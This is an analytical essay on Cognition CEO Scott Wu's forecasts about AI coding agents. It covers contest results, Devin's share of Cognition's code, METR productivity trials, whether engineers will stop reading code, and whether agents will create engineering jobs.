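After one year the evidence was mixed. In July 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, where contestants look for the best solution to an open-ended problem. OpenAI reported a gold-medal score at that summer's International Olympiad in Informatics, high enough for sixth place among the human contestants. At the world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, an AI system would have come second, according to *AI & ICPC International Collegiate Programming Contest*, a post on an investors' forum. OpenAI announced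 that its models had solved all 12 problems, which no human team managed. But ICPC teams consist of students, so these results did not show whether AI could beat the best individual programmer.

Wu's prediction came true in its second year, at the 2026 AtCoder finals. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won the heuristic division by a wide margin, even though the organizers had picked a problem meant to favor people. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least several more days to match its score. In the algorithmic division, where OpenAI's models had not been good enough to compete a year earlier, the system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

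Contest problems are nearly ideal for reinforcement learning. The problem statement contains everything the contestant needs, an automatic judge scores the answer, and nobody has to maintain the program afterward. Even in the heuristic division, the organizers supply the scoring rule. An engineer, however, often has to work out what the customer wants, fit the change into other people's code, and notice when the request itself is a mistake. This is why models can win contests while about half of their work on FrontierCode still isn't good enough for maintainers to merge.

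Wu's theory predicts this gap. If training can make a model excel at any task for which someone has defined success, models should master contests before ordinary engineering, where success is harder to define. The contest result therefore supports his claim about training, but it is little evidence of how quickly people can define success in ordinary engineering.

### Whether progress will jump

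Wu expects no sudden shift within a few years because models still have to learn the practical details of each field. He told Every that this knowledge, not logical reasoning, was already the bottleneck. On Cheeky Pint, he gave the example of Angular, a web application framework, and asked how good anyone could be at Angular migrations without having done one. He said one could consider Cognition "short superintelligence", in the investor's sense of betting against it.

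That is also the assumption behind Cognition's business. The company trains and adapts models that other companies build, and John Collison asked whether better general models would overtake it. Wu called this the "nihilist computer use" view and admitted it was hard to disprove. If a model can use a computer as well as a person can, it may learn Angular from the documentation and a few failed attempts, as a new employee would.

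Shipper similarly objected that agents that learned efficiently on the job would not need experts to build hundreds of training environments. Wu's disagreement with the critics is mostly about timing. He agreed that such agents would come eventually, but thought hand-built environments would work better in the meantime because their designers can control what counts as success.

An earlier jump could start with AI research, without AI having to master every field separately. If models speed up that research, the next models will arrive sooner and may learn other fields with less help. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, wrote in its November 2026 update that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That would fall within the few years Wu had in mind.

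METR studied this effect at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

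Doubling the rate of exponential growth squares the yearly gain. If time horizons grew twice as fast as the recent 10-fold a year, they would grow 100-fold in a year, above the 64-fold top of Wu's range. The recent rate may already include some of the speed-up at Anthropic, so multiplying the two findings together could count part of that speed-up twice.

The best evidence for Wu's side comes from research tasks that have no automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is very close to what Wu calls defining the benchmark. His gradual path is more likely if models remain poor at it, because people will have to keep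 supplying the goals for each new field. Wu would lose his main reason for expecting no jump if models learned to do it well.

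## How much of the work agents do, and when engineers will stop reading code

Wu has also forecast how much of Cognition's own work Devin would do. In May 2025 Devin made about a quarter of the company's pull requests, and Lenny Distilled quotes Wu as expecting "a decent bit more than half by the end of the year". The figures released since then count code or commits rather than pull requests. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request contains one or more commits. The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* (2026) gives the company's figures for Devin's share in December 2025 and May 2026. Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, an interview with co-founder Walden Yan, gives figures for two of the months in between.

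| Date | Devin's share | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 25% | Pull requests | Lenny's Newsletter |
| December 2025 | 13% | Code | The Decoder |
| January 2026 | 16% | Commits | Latent Space |
| March 2026 | 80% | Commits | Latent Space |
| May 2026 | 89% | Committed code | Cognition |

The Decoder's figures are probably shares of newly committed code, though it describes them as shares of Cognition's codebase. For Devin's share of the whole codebase to go from 13% to 89% in five months, the codebase would have had to grow almost eightfold, even if Devin had written every new line after December.

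Wu probably missed his deadline. Devin made 16% of the commits in January, so for it to have made half of the pull requests, everyone else's would have needed more than five times as many commits each. That is possible, since people tend to give agents the smaller jobs. Amplifying also notes that many commits inside Devin's pull requests are recorded under the developer's name, so commit counts understate its share. By March, Devin was making 80% of the commits and very likely more than half of the pull requests too, so the forecast came true about three months late at most.

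These shares don't measure effort. Suppose Devin makes eight pull requests that would each take a person half an hour, while an engineer makes two that take eight hours each. Devin then makes 80% of the pull requests but does 20% of the work. Cognition's pull requests were probably small in May 2025, when Devin merged several hundred a month and the company had 15 engineers. If several hundred means 300, the engineers merged another 900, or about three each per working day.

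Wu said on Cheeky Pint in August 2025 that Devin typically makes 30–40% of all merged pull requests at a "successful" customer. Cognition aims for a large share, so a customer where Devin does little would hardly count as successful, and the figure is weak evidence about the average customer.

Over the winter, Devin, which works alone, took over work at Cognition mainly from agents that engineers supervised at their desks, rather than from engineers writing code by hand. According to TBPN Digest's *Cognition's Scott Wu* (2026), a summary of a February interview, Wu said the company had stopped typing code four or five months earlier. That was in autumn 2025, before Devin's share reached 13% in December. Most of the other 87% must therefore have come from other agents, such as those in Windsurf, the code editor Cognition bought in July 2025. By May, local agents in Windsurf wrote whatever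 Devin did not.

### Does a larger share mean more output?

Yan said that merged pull requests had grown sevenfold in two or three months, while the number of engineers had grown by about 10%. The show notes attribute the sevenfold growth to Devin's pull requests alone. If that is right, and if Devin's share of pull requests rose from 16% to 80% as its share of commits did, the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 7 × 0.16/0.80 = 1.4. By this rough estimate, pull requests per engineer rose by about 27%, far less than Devin's own output.

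Wu says that Devin writes more than 90% of Cognition's internal code. Cognition estimates that coding takes 20% of engineering time, so writing 90% of the code would save at most 18% of an engineer's time, before counting the extra review. The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation* (2026), which quotes Wu's figure, suggests a larger effect, with a tool this capable replacing a significant part of the engineering workforce.

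METR ran a randomized trial between February and June 2025 to measure how AI affects developers' speed. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which they expected to finish within an hour or two. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, usually the Cursor editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them faster, and overestimated the time it saved by about 40 percentage points.

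The trial is weak evidence against Wu's forecasts, because the developers knew their projects very well and mostly worked with an assistant inside an editor. It is stronger evidence against trusting engineers' impressions of their own speed, including those that customers report to Cognition.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between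 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

An experiment can miss most of the time AI saves if developers hold back a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven and 75% on the other three. A developer who submits all ten saves 26%, but one who withholds those three appears to save 5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tests for this pattern in the tasks that developers did submit. The reanalysis estimates a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. That fits METR's explanation, although nobody can recover the missing tasks from the data.

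Surveys include the people who refuse to work without AI, but they rely on respondents' impressions. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, among them engineers, researchers and founders, about their work in early 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that would have taken days to build but adds little to the project. Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains on two measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains.

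This complicates Wu's claim that delegated tasks are easier to measure than code completions. His comparison with the time a task would have taken by hand shows hours saved only if the team would otherwise have done the task. Delegation makes finished tasks easier to count, but it can make the human time spent on them harder to measure. Some developers in METR's second trial, for example, had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while the agent ran.

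Wu's July 2026 criticism of companies that ranked engineers by how many tokens they used is easier to defend. Rogelberg reports that employees at companies including Meta and Amazon used AI just to climb internal leaderboards, and that the companies dropped the tracking after people set agents to useless tasks. Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months, then capped employees at $1,500 a month. Wu still thought tracking usage was reasonable, and said the cost was clearly worth it if engineers could "ship three times more". Cognition's preferred measure, Devin's share of merged pull requests, is open to the same objection, because a customer can raise it by merging changes it does not need.

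### When code stops being the interface

Wu's forecasts about how engineers will work with code have later deadlines:

| Said in | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Code stops being the main interface in two to four years | August 2027 – August 2029 |
| September 2025 | Editors and agents coexist for about three years | Around September 2028 |
| February 2026 | English becomes the source of truth in one to two years | February 2027 – February 2028 |

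The February forecast is due first and is the most demanding. A source of truth is the version that counts when two versions disagree. Today that is the code, because it determines what the program does. TBPN Digest describes Wu's plan for Windsurf as a shift from code files to specifications, design documents and diagrams, with developers reviewing decisions and the product's behavior. If the specification became the source of truth, any mismatch would be an error in the program, and an agent would fix it.

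On Cheeky Pint, John Collison compared this future to how engineers no longer look at assembly, the low-level instructions beneath ordinary code, and Wu agreed. But engineers can ignore assembly because a compiler translates their code by fixed rules. A specification in English leaves gaps, such as the negative balance on the payment page, and an engineer who relies on it may never learn how the agent filled them, because that appears only in the code.

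Practice in late 2026 is well on the way to matching Wu's forecasts about writing code, but further from matching his forecasts about reading it. In *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever*, Russo (2026), an engineering lead at the video company HeyGen, reports not having written implementation code by hand for at least a year. Russo rarely opens code files and usually first sees the code in a pull request, but still reads the changed lines there. The title of StaffEng's interview with Will Maier of Stripe, *I Haven't Opened an IDE Since November*, describes a similar case. Both are enthusiasts who chose to describe their habits, so their accounts show what is possible at a technology company, not what is typical.

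Cognition's products still fit the forecast that editors and agents will coexist. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that in June 2026 Cognition launched Devin Desktop, which is built on Windsurf and has a command center for managing agents and pull requests. Devin Desktop still includes the editor for developers who want it.

### Checking code that nobody reads

In August 2025, Wu responded to worries about agents' mistakes by saying that people review pull requests. In the same interview, he predicted that engineers would mostly stop looking at code. Both statements can be true if something else replaces review by 2027–2029, and the time review takes is a practical reason to replace it. An engineer who spends an hour a day reading changes could handle twice as many, but seven times as many would take up the whole working day. Cognition itself calls code review "the new bottleneck".

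The company offers several partial replacements for reading code. One tool helps people understand complex pull requests faster. Devin can also record the screen while it tests a web application, and Wu told Shao that an engineer might ask a Devin Bot for a video of it testing its work. Latent Space's show notes refer to the "I know it works" moment, when a recording persuades someone to merge. For a new menu or a broken button, a short video may well be better evidence than the code, because it shows what the customer will see.

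But a recording covers only what the agent tried. It can show a payment going through without showing that the program also charges some customers twice, or that one customer can open another's invoices. Automated tests can cover many more cases, but an agent that has misunderstood the ticket may build the same misunderstanding into its tests, which then pass even though the code is wrong. Amplifying found that 45.8% of the merged Devin pull requests it sampled on public GitHub touched a test file. The rest relied on existing tests or had none, although some, such as documentation changes, would not have needed any.

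A second agent can review the first one's work, and it may catch more if it uses a different model. Willison (2026) describes a more cautious process for fixing security flaws in Datasette, a tool for publishing data. Agents running three different models audited the code. For most of the flaws, one of the two developers then created a test that exposed the problem, and the other implemented the fix. This ensured that two people looked at each of these flaws, and it made the same mistake less likely to end up in both the test and the fix. The developers spent almost a week making and reviewing the fixes, so better agents had given them more to check.

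Dropping review has not worked well so far. According to Latent Space's show notes, merging agents' work automatically stops working after about two weeks, and a codebase can decline to the level of its worst engineer. Each change may pass its tests but add a duplicate function or a workaround that makes the next change harder. Lu and colleagues designed FrontierCode to catch such flaws.

Ewerlöf (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Coding is NOT solved*, that people who own a program have to understand it and cannot hand that understanding to AI. The essay accepts that nobody needs to read the code for prototypes, personal software or cyberattacks, where someone else bears the risk. Managers are already responsible for programs they have never read, as Wu could point out, but they rely on engineers who have read them. Under his forecast, few engineers would still do so.

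Wu's prediction could also come true even if none of these problems is solved. Engineers may stop reading code because there is too much of it, and most of Devin's merged pull requests on public GitHub already have no review record. A fair test of whether agents have earned enough trust for their code to go unread would compare serious failures in code that people had read with those in similar code that they hadn't.

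### Will there be more engineers?

Wu expects agents to create more engineering jobs. He appeals to the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal use by making steam power cheaper. Wu told Collison that the world never seems to run out of demand for software, and pointed to outdated and buggy banking and healthcare sites. In February 2026 he said that customers who use Devin for a database migration immediately ask how to speed up the rest of their plans.

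For this to create jobs, demand for software has to grow faster than productivity. If each engineer produces three times as much, companies need more engineers only if customers want more than three times as much software. Economists measure how strongly demand responds to price with an elasticity, ε. If productivity rises by a factor *g*, the price falls by the same factor and ε is constant, the amount of engineering work changes by a factor of *g*^(ε − 1), so it grows only if ε is above 1. With *g* = 3, an elasticity of 1.5 raises the amount of work by 73%, while an elasticity of 0.5 cuts it by 42%.

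The elasticity of demand needed is higher if the price falls by less than productivity rises, for instance because computing costs or profits absorb part of the gain. If productivity triples but the price only halves, demand still has to triple, which requires an elasticity of about 1.6. Wu's examples show that people want better software, but not how much more they would buy at a lower price.

The comparison with coal also holds only if each new program still needs enough of engineers' time. Otherwise, cheaper software increases the use of agents but not of engineers. Wu thinks programs will still need that time, because people make the decisions. But the better agents get at making decisions, the more demand for software has to grow to keep the same number of engineers busy.

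At Citigroup, 14,000 engineers use Devin. Shao reports that chief executive Jane Fraser said in October 2026 that Devin had made in-house development more efficient. The bank had taken work back from outside vendors, and its spending on technology vendors had fallen by 30% in a year. Some of that work has probably moved to Citigroup's own staff, and some to Devin. The bank could be producing more software while paying fewer people, including those at its vendors, but Fraser's figure isn't enough to tell because it covers only part of the bank's software spending. Someone who counts only a customer's own engineers could miss job losses at its vendors.

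Beginners could lose out even if the total number of jobs grows. Wu told Every that the most junior people used to get the most boring work, and that Devin now does it. He expects newcomers to skip that stage and start as architects or managers of agents. Lenny's Newsletter gave its interview with him a blunter title, *How Devin replaces your junior engineers with infinite AI interns*. The path Wu describes depends on companies letting beginners make decisions once reserved for experienced staff. At Cognition, 21 of the first 35 or so employees had already founded a company, so its early hiring was not an example of this.

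Broader hiring figures are hard to interpret. Forkast reports that engineering headcount at major technology firms was 11% lower in 2025 than in 2019, while engineers' share rose from 46% to 55%. If both figures described total staff, those firms would have shrunk by about a quarter, so the figures more likely describe hiring. In that case, companies hired fewer engineers but reduced other hiring more. That would mildly support Wu's view of how much companies value engineers, but most of the period came before agents could do much of engineers' work.
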